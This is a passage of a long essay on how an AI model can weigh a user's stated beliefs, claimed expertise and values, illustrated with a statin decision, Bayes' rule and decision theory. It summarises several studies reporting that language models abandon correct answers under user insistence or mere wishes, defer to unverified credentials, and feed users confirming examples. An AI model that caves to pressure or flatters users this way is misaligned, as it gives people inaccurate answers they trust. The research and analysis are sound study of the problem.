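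The 50% and 10% are invented figures. The real ones would differ between subjects, and a developer would have to estimate them from conversations in which somebody knows the right answer. In some cases the exact figures hardly matter. For example, the trials leave an assistant close to certain, say 99.9%, that statins prevent some heart attacks. If the statin user's conviction has a ratio of 5, the chance that the assistant is wrong rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, so the assistant can give the belief some weight and still contradict it flatly.

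### What should raise the ratio

A user's statement can be much stronger evidence when it reports something they observed first-hand. If a user says the label on their bottle reads 40 mg, they are very probably right, because few people would say so if it read 20. The extra weight applies only to what the user observed. If someone says a statin gave them muscle pain, their statement is better evidence that they have the pain than that the statin caused it.

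Relevant expertise also raises the ratio, mainly because experts seldom object to correct answers. Suppose pharmacists object to 60% of wrong answers about drug interactions and 2% of right ones. The ratio is then 30, so a pharmacist's objection raises the chance that the answer is wrong from 5% to 61%. A pharmacist's opinion on tax law deserves no more weight than anyone else's.

When a user cites a source that the assistant can read, the assistant can judge the claim by how reliable the source is and whether it supports the claim, instead of relying on the user's word. If the assistant can't open the source, it has only the user's word that the source exists and says what they claim.

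A user's insistence should add very little weight to their belief, because people who are sure of something insist on it just as readily when they are wrong. A user who says "I'm only guessing" does deserve less weight than one who doesn't, but an assistant rarely knows how well a particular user's confidence matches their accuracy. Displeasure shows what the user hoped to read, not whether the answer is wrong. A user's religion or politics has no bearing on how often they are right about statins. But if their background has given them relevant experience, for example of how a religious community conducts its funerals, the assistant should give weight to that experience.

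Language models don't follow this pattern very closely. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of small open models on multiple-choice questions. They measured how much a sentence in the prompt naming one option reduced the lead of the model's own answer over that option. They called this reduction the "push" and expressed it in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Because logarithms turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, the push is in effect the logarithm of the likelihood ratio that the model gives the sentence.

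A professor's statement generally shifted answers more than a statement from a stranger whom the prompt described as almost always wrong, which is reasonable. But on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, a user who wrote "I insist the answer is X" generally shifted answers more than the professor did. Even mentioning that X was one of the listed options, which is no evidence that X is correct, had between half and all of the professor's effect. Much of the apparent deference may therefore be a response to seeing an option named.

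Models also changed their answers when users only expressed a wish. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, included prompts in which the user wanted a particular wrong answer without claiming that it was right, such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by the option. Llama-3.1-8B switched to the wrong answer on 57.7% of questions it had previously answered correctly, and Qwen2.5-7B on 73.6%. A wish like this is not evidence that the answer is right, so its likelihood ratio should be 1. Both models are small and date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

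Models can also go wrong by ignoring their own confidence. Under Bayes' rule, the same objection should overturn many weakly held answers but few firmly held ones. In Yao and colleagues' tests, when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the released models gave up more than half of their least certain correct answers. That might be reasonable, as the 60% row of the table shows, but they also gave up between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones. When the user named an alternative, OLMo-2 abandoned all of its most certain answers, and Llama-3.1 and Mistral abandoned nearly all of theirs. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would have kept more of the answers it was sure of. Qwen2.5 kept most of its most certain answers, so training doesn't have to produce this behaviour. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning,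 and might have done better if they could reason first.

### Expertise that an assistant cannot verify

Anyone can claim to be a physician, and an assistant usually can't check. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 million trials in which a user posing as a physician, nurse, medical student or layperson pressed a false medical claim on one of five open-weight models. When the user challenged an answer the model had already got right, the model gave in to 9.0% of supposed physicians and 5.1% of supposed laypeople. After adjustment for differences between questions and models, the odds of giving in were 2.6 times as high for physicians as for laypeople. The models also gave in more often to medical students (8.2%) than to nurses (5.8%), even though a working nurse has more clinical experience than most students.

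Every claim in these trials was false, so every concession counted as a failure. Real physicians who contradict an assistant are presumably right more often than laypeople, so some extra deference to them makes sense, though the trials can't show how much.

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that the same wrong hint lowered the accuracy of three small models most when it was attributed to a board-certified physician, and less as the claimed expertise fell. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports a similar pattern across several subjects, and adds that models became more confident in their errors when an apparent expert endorsed those errors. The endorsements had the most influence in mathematics, where they should matter less because a model can often check the answer itself.

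A claimed credential should count for something, but false claims quickly reduce its value. Suppose half the people who say they are pharmacists really are. The real ones object to 60% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones, as before, and the rest object to 50% and 10%, like ordinary users. Together, they object to 55% of wrong answers and 6% of right ones, a ratio of about 9. An objection then raises the chance that the answer is wrong from 5% to 33%, compared with 61% for a verified pharmacist. If nine in ten claimants are genuine, the chance rises to 53%. Even a few impostors noticeably weaken the evidence because real pharmacists so rarely object to a correct answer.

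An assistant can avoid much of this guesswork by asking for the reason. A real pharmacist can usually name the interaction or the reference in a sentence, which the assistant can then assess instead of the credential. This only works if the assistant examines the reply, because users can invent references too. When Ping and colleagues' simulated users cited several made-up sources in their opening message, models agreed with the false claim 3.1% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the users cited nothing. When users cited made-up sources after the model had answered, models gave in less often, with the rate falling from 8.7% to 5.7%. This may be because the models examined the sources at greater length at that stage, as their written reasoning shows.

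### Separating evidence from social pressure

When a model moves towards a user's opinion, it is hard to tell whether it is being sycophantic or treating the opinion as evidence. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate the two on questions that often have no agreed answer: whether an action is moral, whether a culture would find it acceptable, and how an unfinished conversation will end.

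They first asked a model for several probabilities: that an outcome X would occur, that some piece of evidence E would appear if X were true and if it were false, and that X would occur given E. From the first three they calculated what the last one should have been:

P*(X|E) = P(E|X) · P(X) / [P(E|X) · P(X) + P(E|not X) · (1 − P(X))]

The model's Bayesian error is the distance between this figure and the one it gave. The method tests whether a model's beliefs are consistent with each other, so nobody has to know whether X is true. A model with absurd but consistent beliefs would therefore pass.

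Atwell and colleagues then asked for the probability of X given E in three ways. One prompt included no opinion, one added that a named person believed X, and one had the user say "I believe" X. All six models in the main results shifted their estimates more when the belief was the user's than when it was the named person's. The extra shift in log-odds ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for the smallest Llama 3.2 model. Assuming natural logarithms, those shifts would raise a probability of 50% to about 52% and 76%, respectively.

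These shifts towards the user's view usually increased a model's error when its estimate was already above the Bayesian figure, and usually reduced it when the estimate was too low. With GPT-4o mini, for example, the error rose by 0.097 in the first case and fell by 0.104 in the second. The average error over all cases hardly changed, so a tester who looked only at the average might conclude that the user's opinion did no harm.

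Atwell and colleagues call the improvement a "compensatory distortion" because the model gets closer to the right figure for the wrong reason. Suppose the evidence should raise a model's confidence in X from 50% to 80%, but the model stops at 65%. When the user says they believe X, the model goes to 78%, which is almost right. If the evidence had pointed the other way, the model should have gone down to 20% but would have stopped at 35%. The same push from the user would then have taken it up to 51%, about where it started. The model gives evidence too little weight, and the user's stated belief hides this fault only when the evidence supports that belief.

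The comparison between the user and a named stranger is fair only if neither knows more than the other. That seems true of these tasks, but a user describing their own family would know more than a stranger and deserve more weight. The Bayesian figure also leaves out the user's opinion, so a model that gave a well-informed user the right weight could show a larger Bayesian error than one that ignored them.

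Atwell and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest Llama model on its own most consistent answers. In the simplest version of the test, this made the model more even-handed, largely by making it defer more to other people. The extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a named third person rose from about zero to 0.66.

### Sycophancy as a form of updating

If models also change their answers to match the beliefs of people other than the user, a tendency to please the user can't fully explain the changes. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that models revise their answers in response to new information in a conversation, which is generally useful, and that factual sycophancy is one way this process fails.

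They tested four newer models, two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra). Each model saw multiple-choice questions it had already answered correctly, now with an added sentence that endorsed a plausible wrong option. The models chose that option more often when the user endorsed it than when a friend or another person with no stated credentials did, which fits BASIL's finding. But they followed experts, textbooks and lookup tools far more often than they followed the user, and they followed a source more often when its stated accuracy was higher. When the user and a more trustworthy source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's option.

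Much of this deference was reasonable, even though it led to wrong answers. A source that is right 90% of the time on ten-option questions, and spreads its errors evenly, names a given option 90% of the time if that option is correct and about 1% of the time if it isn't. Its answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 81, close to that of the document in the worked example. For this reason, Shapira and colleagues judge a revision by the support available when the model made it, not by whether the new answer is correct.

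In another test, researchers told models either that the user would see the answer and could reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases, and separate checks showed that the models understood who would see the answer. This counts against the idea that models are trying to win approval in the moment. Approval could still be the origin of the behaviour, since a habit of agreeing learned in training could persist when the user won't see the answer.

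In the last experiment, Shapira and colleagues modified two small open models. They identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, whose removal should make sycophantic answers less likely without disturbing ordinary ones, and set them to zero. Llama-3.1-8B then gave in to users on 37.5% of the test questions, down from 57.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B on 29.4%, down from 51.3%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size made almost no difference, and the models' general abilities changed little.

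After pruning, the models also became less responsive to good information. When Llama had a question wrong and a reliable source gave it the right answer, its shift towards that answer fell by more than half, from 6.14 to 2.86 in log-odds. Its shift towards a user's wrong answer fell by only about a third. In Qwen, the shift towards the user's wrong answer fell more than the shift towards the reliable source's right one. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so deferring to users and accepting reliable corrections seem to depend on some of the same weights, but not all. The pruning had no consistent effect on flattering feedback or social sycophancy, which may have other causes.

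A low flip rate (the share of cases in which a model changes its answer after the user objects) can therefore reflect either good judgement or stubbornness. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion only 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. But it also adopted a credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, even though half of those suggestions were correct.

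Shapira and colleagues think the right weight for a user's stated confidence or claimed expertise depends on the role people want the system to play and on the stakes, so they don't specify one. Bayes' rule can partly separate the factual questions from the decision about what to do. How often physicians are right when they contradict an assistant is a factual matter that doesn't depend on the stakes, but the stakes do affect how the assistant should act on the result. A 21% chance that a trivia answer is wrong is a reason to check it again, while the same chance of error in a drug dose is a reason to tell the user not to take it until a pharmacist has confirmed it. The factual questions are still difficult because nobody has measured most of the likelihood ratios that Bayes' rule needs. Shapira and colleagues use the rule as a standard for judging updates, without assuming that models calculate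 this way.

### When a user's belief comes back as evidence

Users also treat what an assistant tells them as evidence. Batista and Griffiths, in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how this can mislead even a perfectly rational user. Their user has seen some data, d₀, picks a hypothesis in proportion to how probable it seems, and tells a chatbot about it. An unbiased chatbot would reply with new data drawn from the world, and over many exchanges the user would approach the truth. An agreeable chatbot replies with data drawn from the user's own hypothesis, which the user takes for independent evidence. Averaged over users and replies, the result is

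E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

where d₁ is the chatbot's reply and h is any hypothesis. On average, users' beliefs after the conversation are the same as before, so nobody is any nearer the truth as a group. Individual users do change. Suppose the data make one hypothesis 70% probable and its rival 30%. Seven users in ten name the first and three name the second, and each then gets example after example that fits. Eventually all ten are nearly certain, and they are still split seven to three.

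Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds they stated a hypothesis and their confidence in it, and between rounds a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence that fitted the rule.

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
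|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the participant's hypothesis | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (default behaviour) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Participants using the default chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm whatever they thought. In a fifth group, the chatbot praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about which sequences to choose, and 11.8% found the rule. This suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than flattery would have. The gap between the default and random groups is large, but other comparisons are weaker. The difference in discovery between the confirming and contradicting chatbots could easily be chance (p = 0.143), and more people dropped out of the random group than any other before giving a final confidence rating. A guess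 about a number puzzle is also very different from a belief that someone has held for years.

The confirming chatbot could reinforce a wrong guess without saying anything false. For someone who thought the rule was "increases by two", 8-10-12 is a correct example, but it doesn't help them test that guess. An assistant could similarly make the statin user more confident that statins prevent nothing by describing real people who took them for years and still had heart attacks. To avoid this, an assistant has to choose evidence without regard to what the user already thinks, or look for evidence that would be different if the user were wrong.

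An assistant also has reason to discount a user's insistence because its own replies may have caused it. A hesitant user who becomes adamant during a conversation may have learned something, or may only have read several replies that agreed with them. In the second case, an assistant that defers to the user's new confidence is treating its own earlier answers as evidence.

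## How a user's values should shape a recommendation

Once an assistant has judged how likely a statin is to help, it still has to decide what to recommend to someone who hates taking pills. In most cases, it should estimate the probability of each outcome from the evidence and use the user's values to judge how good or bad that outcome would be. It can then combine the two by calculating expected utility. An assistant can use expected utility to think through one decision without accepting the rest of the preferentist approach.

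In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) writes that choosing rationally requires justified beliefs about the options, their possible outcomes, and how probable and valuable those outcomes are. An assistant can often supply most of this, but the values have to come from the user. A conversation may help the user work out what those values are.

### The statin calculation

Suppose a statin would cut the user's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke by a quarter, from 12% to 9%, and suppose the user counts such an event as a loss of 100 units. The benefit of the drug is then

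risk × relative reduction × loss = 0.12 × 0.25 × 100 = 3 units

Treatment is worthwhile only if its burden, meaning ten years of daily pills and any side effects, is below 3 units. Each total in the table is the burden plus the expected loss from a heart attack or stroke, so smaller totals are better.

| User | Total expected loss with the statin | Total expected loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of 1, accepts the evidence | 9 + 1 = 10 | 12 |
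| Burden of 5, accepts the evidence | 9 + 5 = 14 | 12 |
| Burden of 1, thinks statins do nothing | 12 + 1 = 13 | 12 |
| Burden of 5, thinks statins do nothing | 12 + 5 = 17 | 12 |

A user with a burden of 1 should accept the statin, and a user with a burden of 5 may refuse it. If both wrongly believe that statins do nothing, both will refuse, but the mistake changes only the first user's decision, since the second could reasonably refuse anyway. The assistant should correct the belief either way, because it doesn't know which user it is talking to.

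When a user says "I hate taking daily pills," the assistant still doesn't know how large the burden is. It could ask, "Out of 100 people like you who took the pill for ten years, how many would have to avoid a heart attack or stroke for you to think it was worth it?" Someone who answers "five" has a burden of 5 on this scale. People may find the question hard, and the wording probably affects their answers, but even a rough answer helps when it is far from 3.

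If the assistant can't ask, it can make the recommendation conditional. For example, it could say that statins do work and would spare roughly 3 in 100 people with this risk a heart attack or stroke over ten years. It could add that refusing is reasonable for someone who would rather accept that extra risk than take a pill every day, and that the doctor's advice is sound for anyone else. This fits in the three sentences the user asked for.

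### How good the figures are

The reduction of a quarter is illustrative but close to the trial evidence. The US Preventive Services Task Force is an independent panel that advises on preventive care. Its *Statin Use for the Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease in Adults* (2022) pools 15 trials and finds a 28% reduction in cardiovascular events (95% confidence interval 19% to 36%). For a 12% risk, that raises the break-even burden from 3 to about 3.4, with a range of 2.3 to 4.3. The trials followed people for 3.3 years on average, so applying the result to ten years assumes that the relative reduction stays the same.

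Other estimates differ more. University of Michigan Frankel Cardiovascular Center's *Effects of statins on heart attack or stroke risk* gives a fall from 10 events per 100 people to 8, a reduction of only a fifth. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the health service in England, estimates a larger benefit. According to Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, NICE estimates that statins prevent 40 events per 1,000 people at a 10% risk and 70 per 1,000 at a 20% risk. Interpolating between those figures gives a break-even burden of about 4.6 for the statin user. For a user with a burden of 1 or 5, the answer is the same whichever estimate is used, though NICE's figures only narrowly support the answer for a burden of 5. An assistant should tell a user with a burden of 3 or 4 that the answer depends on which estimate is right.

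The 12% is also uncertain. *Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (Blumenthal, Morris and colleagues, 2026) is the current American guideline on cholesterol and other blood fats. It replaces the pooled cohort equations with a newer calculator called PREVENT, partly because the older equations often overestimated risk. If the user's 12% came from the older equations and PREVENT gave 8%, a reduction of a quarter would be worth only 2 units. The user would also move from the guideline's high-risk group (10% or more) to its intermediate group (5% to just under 10%). For intermediate-risk patients who would prefer to avoid medication, Blumenthal and colleagues consider it reasonable to postpone treatment if a scan finds no calcium in the coronary arteries and they have no higher-risk condition, such as diabetes after the age of 40 or current smoking. The doctor would then repeat the scan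 in three to seven years. So an assistant that knows the user hates pills has good reason to ask which calculator produced the 12%, though it might skip that question with someone happy to take a statin.

Guidelines contain value judgements too. Blumenthal and colleagues note that at a ten-year risk of 3%, a moderate dose prevents as many events as it causes cases of diabetes. They conclude that above 3%, the expected benefit exceeds the potential harm for most people. This comparison treats a new case of diabetes as being as bad as a heart attack or stroke. That is probably cautious, since many people would consider a heart attack worse, but the comparison leaves out the nuisance of taking a daily pill.

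For people with a risk of 7.5% to just under 10%, the USPSTF says the decision should depend on how the patient weighs a small potential benefit against the potential harms and the inconvenience of taking a daily pill. From 10% upwards, it recommends that doctors prescribe a statin to people aged 40 to 75 who have at least one risk factor, such as high blood pressure, if the patient agrees after hearing the reasons. If a statin cuts the risk by a quarter, the break-even burden at a 10% risk is 2.5 units, so the recommendation makes sense if most people find daily pills less of a burden than that, though a user who hates pills may be an exception.

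### Why the two inputs should stay separate

Suppose an assistant notices that a user dislikes pills and, to be agreeable, describes statins as cutting risk by a tenth instead of a quarter. The apparent benefit falls from 3 units to 1.2. A user who puts the burden of taking pills at 2 units would then refuse a drug that is worth taking by their own standards, because the assistant has counted their dislike of pills twice, once as a burden and once as a smaller benefit.

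The opposite mistake is to decide what this user values based on evidence about other people. An assistant might recommend the statin because most patients find a daily pill only a minor nuisance. Data about other patients can help predict whether the user will get used to the pills, and the user might want to know that many people do. But the user may be unusual, and the assistant shouldn't use an average to overrule what they say about how much a daily pill bothers them.

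An assistant can also bias a recommendation without changing any figures. Suppose a statin would lower a user's risk from 12 in 100 to 9 in 100. "Statins cut your risk by a quarter" and "97 out of 100 people like you would get the same result without the drug" would both be true, but the first makes the drug sound much more impressive. NICE tells doctors to present the absolute risk numerically. Giving the absolute risks both with and without the drug helps the user apply their own values.

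A user's values can properly affect which facts an assistant mentions. A user who dreads a stroke more than a heart attack should hear about the two separately, because the USPSTF found a 33% reduction in heart attacks and only a 22% reduction in strokes. A user who hates pills will want to know how much diet and exercise could achieve. But an assistant should not leave out the trial results because the user would rather not see them, since the user needs those results to judge any of the options.

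Expected utility may leave out one thing that users legitimately bring to a decision, which is their attitude to risk. Villiger acknowledges that the theory has rivals. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed one in which a person may give extra weight to bad outcomes without being irrational. On her theory, a person values a gamble with two outcomes at

worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

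where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p². The statin raises the probability of avoiding an event from 0.88 to 0.91, so for this person the benefit is 100 × (0.91² − 0.88²), or about 5.4 units instead of 3. A cautious user with a burden of 5 should then accept the statin. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of caution is rational. If it is, an assistant can't derive a recommendation from the probabilities and the value of each outcome alone, and has to find out how the user feels about gambling with their health.

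### How much evidence is enough

The main complication is inductive risk, the risk of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgements because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. They must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept the hypothesis, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer needs much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

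A short calculation shows why. Suppose that acting on a claim costs a if it is false, and failing to act on it costs b if it is true. Acting has the lower expected cost when the probability of the claim is above

a / (a + b)

If acting on a false claim is as bad as failing to act on a true one, the threshold for acting is 50%. If acting on a false claim is 99 times worse, the threshold is 99%. As with the trivia answer and the drug dose in the previous section, the stakes change what to do but not the probability. Suppose an assistant is 95% sure that a herbal supplement is safe to take with a user's medication, but if it is wrong, the combination could cause dangerous bleeding. The user should check with a pharmacist first, but an assistant that called the supplement "probably unsafe" to get them to do so would be misreporting the evidence.

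The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. That is close to the rule this section began with, and it works well for an assistant that can tell the user "95%". But Rudner had anticipated this reply and pointed out that settling on a probability means accepting a claim about how strong the evidence is.

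Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 with the example of a study in which rats ate dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue on three occasions between 1978 and 1990 and disagreed about how many showed tumours. The borderline slides had to be classified before anyone could calculate a cancer rate. Counting too many as tumours could lead to unnecessary regulation, and counting too few could endanger people's health. So the consequences of error may affect how data are classified as well as how they are used. Douglas later distinguished two roles for values. People may use them to help decide whether the evidence is sufficient, but not as a reason to believe a claim, which would be wishful thinking.

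Assistants sometimes have to decide whether a weakly supported risk is worth mentioning. According to the USPSTF, observational studies have linked statins to muscle pain, but nine trials with 46,388 participants found no more muscle pain with statins than with a placebo. The trials are better evidence about cause, since people who know they are taking a statin may blame it for ordinary aches. Most users would lose little if an assistant left out the observational studies. A professional dancer might want to hear about them, because even a small chance of muscle trouble could matter to their career. The dancer's values justify mentioning the risk on weaker evidence, but the assistant should give the same estimate of that risk that it would give anyone else.

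How cautious an assistant should be also depends on who would bear the consequences of a mistake. A company that worries about lawsuits may want its assistant to refer every medical question to a doctor, which protects the company more than it helps a user with a simple question. When the user bears most of the consequences, the user's own view of which mistake would be worse should usually count for more. If other people would be harmed, the assistant should consider their losses too.

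### How doctors and lawyers divide the decision

Shared decision-making in medicine already resembles the rule, since the doctor explains the options and their likely results and the patient says what matters to them. NICE's *Patient decision aid information* (2014) describes leaflets that set out the options, with their likely outcomes and uncertainties, to help patients choose in line with their values. One of them, NICE's *Should I take a statin?*, covers how much a statin would reduce the patient's risk and what taking one involves.

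Doctors disagree about how far their role should go beyond this. In 1992, the physicians Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel described four models of the doctor-patient relationship that differ mainly in their assumptions about the patient's values.

In the paternalistic model, doctor and patient share objective standards of what is best, so the doctor can choose the treatment and encourage the patient to agree. A paternalistic doctor would press the statin user to take the drug. In the informative model, patients know their own values and lack only facts. The doctor supplies the facts, the patient chooses, and the doctor carries out the choice.

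In the interpretive model, patients' values are often unclear or in conflict, and the doctor works like a counsellor who helps them understand what they want. This doctor would ask what the statin user hates about pills. In the deliberative model, patients' values can also change for the better through discussion, and the doctor acts as a teacher or friend. This doctor might argue that the user should care more about their future health, but would not coerce them.

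The rule that probabilities should come from evidence and values from the user is essentially the informative model. The Emanuels objected that this model reduces the doctor to a technician and treats people's values as fixed. They thought autonomy involves reflecting on whether one's values are the right ones, as well as having control over a decision. They preferred the deliberative model as an ideal but accepted the others in some situations, such as paternalism when an emergency leaves no time to obtain consent.

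Their objection is a good reason for an assistant to do more than recite figures when a user seems unsure what they want, but a weaker reason to argue with users' values. A doctor who argues with a patient's values usually knows the patient, whereas an assistant may know only a few sentences about the user and, as noted earlier, has far wider influence. For the statin user, an interpretive approach seems best. The assistant would ask why the user hates pills, as it would under a thick model of value, and then leave the weighing to the user. An assistant has much less reason to avoid challenging a user's priorities if the user asks it to.

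The American Bar Association's model rules of conduct divide decisions between lawyer and client more explicitly. Lawyers must follow the client's decisions about goals, such as whether to settle, and consult the client about the means. They must also exercise independent judgement and give candid advice, even when the client will not like it. A client can sometimes choose to fight a hopeless lawsuit, but the lawyer has to tell them that they will probably lose. Under the rules, representing a client does not mean endorsing the client's moral or political views. An assistant can similarly help someone carry out a decision without endorsing it, for example by helping them tell a doctor that they don't want a statin.

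Under the model rules' official commentary, a lawyer may take an experienced client's request for purely technical advice at face value, but may need to tell an inexperienced client that more is at stake than the technical question. The same approach seems sensible when a user asks only how to stop taking a statin. A pharmacist who asks this probably doesn't need a reminder of why doctors prescribe the drug.

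Professional norms don't transfer neatly to an assistant, for the reasons given earlier, but both professions show that it is possible to serve someone's goals and still tell them unwelcome facts.

### Sharing a user's reasons or their decision

An adviser can start from someone's values and still recommend an option they didn't expect. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested whether people like such advice. They recruited 121 people in the United States and Britain, measured their values with a 21-item questionnaire and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each of which set two values against each other. One was a choice between going to a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation, which set kindness to people one is close to against achievement.

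Three AI advisers answered every dilemma. For a participant who scored higher on kindness than on achievement, their answers to the birthday dilemma were as follows:

- The adviser aligned on both counts recommended the party, because being there shows care for the friend.
- The adviser aligned only on the decision also recommended the party, because turning up would strengthen the person's reputation.
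- The adviser aligned only on the reasons recommended staying at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

When asked which adviser they would want to consult about a similar decision, participants chose the one that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that shared both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. The adviser that shared only their reasons led the one that shared both by 8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 13.7).

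The experiment doesn't establish that people want advisers who disagree with them. Park and colleagues never asked participants what they would do in each dilemma. They inferred the "aligned" decision from the questionnaire, so some participants who chose the adviser that supposedly disagreed with them may have agreed with it. Someone can value kindness above achievement and still think that the presentation matters more than one party. The preferred adviser may also have offered the most appealing compromise, since it let people pursue the competing option while feeling that they were honouring the value they cared about most. Shared reasons didn't help in every case, since participants showed no clear preference for the adviser that shared their reasons when both advisers recommended the aligned decision.

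When participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as handling a conflict with someone close, replying to friends who wanted advice or screening job candidates, their preferences shifted 12.9 points from the adviser that shared only their reasons towards the fully aligned one. However, they did not reliably prefer any adviser for these tasks. They declined help in 12% of choices about consulting an adviser, 27% of those about letting it draft a message for them to review, and 38% of those about letting it act for them.

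A plausible explanation for the shift is that people can ignore advice they dislike, so a different recommendation does them little harm and may be interesting. They can't ignore an assistant's decisions as easily once it acts for them. But participants saw the advisers' answers to the original dilemmas and had to guess how the advisers would handle the new tasks, which could also have changed their preferences. The comparison between consulting and acting is easier to interpret because it used the same six situations. In that comparison, the share of refusals rose by 26 points. All the choices were hypothetical.

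The study measured which advisers people prefer, and people may prefer bad advice, but it still counts against the assumption that respecting someone's values means recommending whatever those values seem to favour. The statin user, for example, might hate pills because they value independence. An assistant could tell them that a stroke would threaten their independence far more than a pill does. It would then be using the user's own values to argue for the option they want to reject, which would be legitimate if it also gave the true size of the risk and accepted that the user might still refuse.

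### When values run out

Sometimes a user has all the relevant facts, has thought about their values and still can't say which option is better. That needn't mean the options are exactly equal. Villiger follows the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable and close in value, but so different in kind that neither is better and the person shouldn't be indifferent between them. Villiger's example is choosing between becoming a physician, which represents helping others, and becoming a philosopher, which represents pursuing truth.

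Chang describes two ways to choose between such options, drifting and committing. A person who drifts picks one without standing behind any particular reason for it. Committing means putting one's will behind some feature of an option, which creates a new reason to choose it. Villiger thinks an assistant can do little more for someone who drifts than a coin toss would. It can help someone commit by discussing the options or by suggesting a consideration that the person then makes their own. Asking an assistant which career to choose and simply obeying would not count as committing, because the reasons would not be the person's own.

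Philosophers who reject parity think such choices are hard because the person lacks some relevant fact, because "better" is vague, or because the values can't be compared at all. An assistant can't settle this dispute, but it can test for missing facts by asking what would change the user's mind. If nothing it could find out would help, there is no point in gathering more information. Past behaviour won't reveal parity because, as Villiger points out, someone who has committed to tennis over football will keep choosing tennis, exactly as if they had preferred it all along. He suggests programming systems to flag possible cases of parity, for example when the options differ in the kind of value they offer and neither is better on every relevant dimension.

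Other choices are hard because they can change the person who makes them. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if people can learn what it is like only by having it and it may also change what they care about. Becoming a parent is the standard example. People without children can't know how much they would value being a parent, and having a child might make them care much less about going out and much more about evenings at home. A calculation like the one for the statin would need a number for how much the user will value being a parent, which the user doesn't have.

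An assistant could try to predict that number from the experiences of similar people, but Villiger doubts this would work. Utilities have no common scale, so another person's "80" means nothing for this user unless something links the two scales. Ratings such as "liked" or "extremely liked" are easier to collect, but people may use the words differently. Some bioethicists have proposed a "personalised patient preference predictor", which would also learn from a patient's emails and social media posts. Villiger replies that this mostly places the patient in a narrower group. The predictor would use either other people's values about the outcome or the patient's own values about something else.

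That argument seems too strong if it means such predictions are useless. Villiger accepts that it can be rational to follow a film recommendation based partly on other people's choices, and the experiences of a thousand similar parents are surely of some use to a person deciding whether to have a child. His better point is that someone whose values will change has to decide how much weight to give to what they care about now and how much to what they would care about later, and even perfect predictions can't determine that.

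Taking a statin is unlikely to transform anyone, and a user who is unsure how much they would mind the pills can usually try them for a few months and stop. A severe stroke could transform them, and they can't try living with its effects first. The user has probably never had a stroke, so the 100 units assigned to it in the statin calculation may be less reliable than the figure for the burden of the pills. An assistant can describe how strokes differ in severity and what survivors report about their lives, and then ask whether the user still wants to refuse the statin.

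## Answering moral and interpersonal questions

The statin user bears most of the consequences of refusing the drug, which is a good reason to let their values decide. People also ask assistants about situations where someone else has a stake, and they often want to know whether they behaved well. Stanford (2026) reports that almost a third of American teenagers have used AI for "serious conversations" instead of turning to other people. Suppose a user writes:

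> I lost my job two years ago and never told my partner. I leave the house every morning as if I were going to work, and I pay my half of the bills from savings. She has enough to worry about, so I was protecting her. Please tell me I did the right thing.

No measurement could show whether this user did the right thing, in the way that trials can show how often statins prevent heart attacks. Two people could agree on every fact about the couple and still disagree about whether the user acted rightly. But some answers are better supported than others. Someone making a moral judgement can rely on a false factual claim, overlook a person the decision affects, or apply a standard they would reject if the positions were reversed. The user's defence depends on the partner being better off not knowing, but she may be planning around an income that doesn't exist. The user would probably also object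 if she had hidden the same thing from them. An answer that addresses these points is better than one that ignores them, whether or not there are moral facts of the kind Mackie denied.

### Shared norms, contested questions and tastes

The message raises several questions, and an assistant should not treat them all alike.

| Kind of question | Example | What an answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Widely shared norm | May someone deceive a partner about their job for two years? | Apply the norm, even if the user won't like the result |
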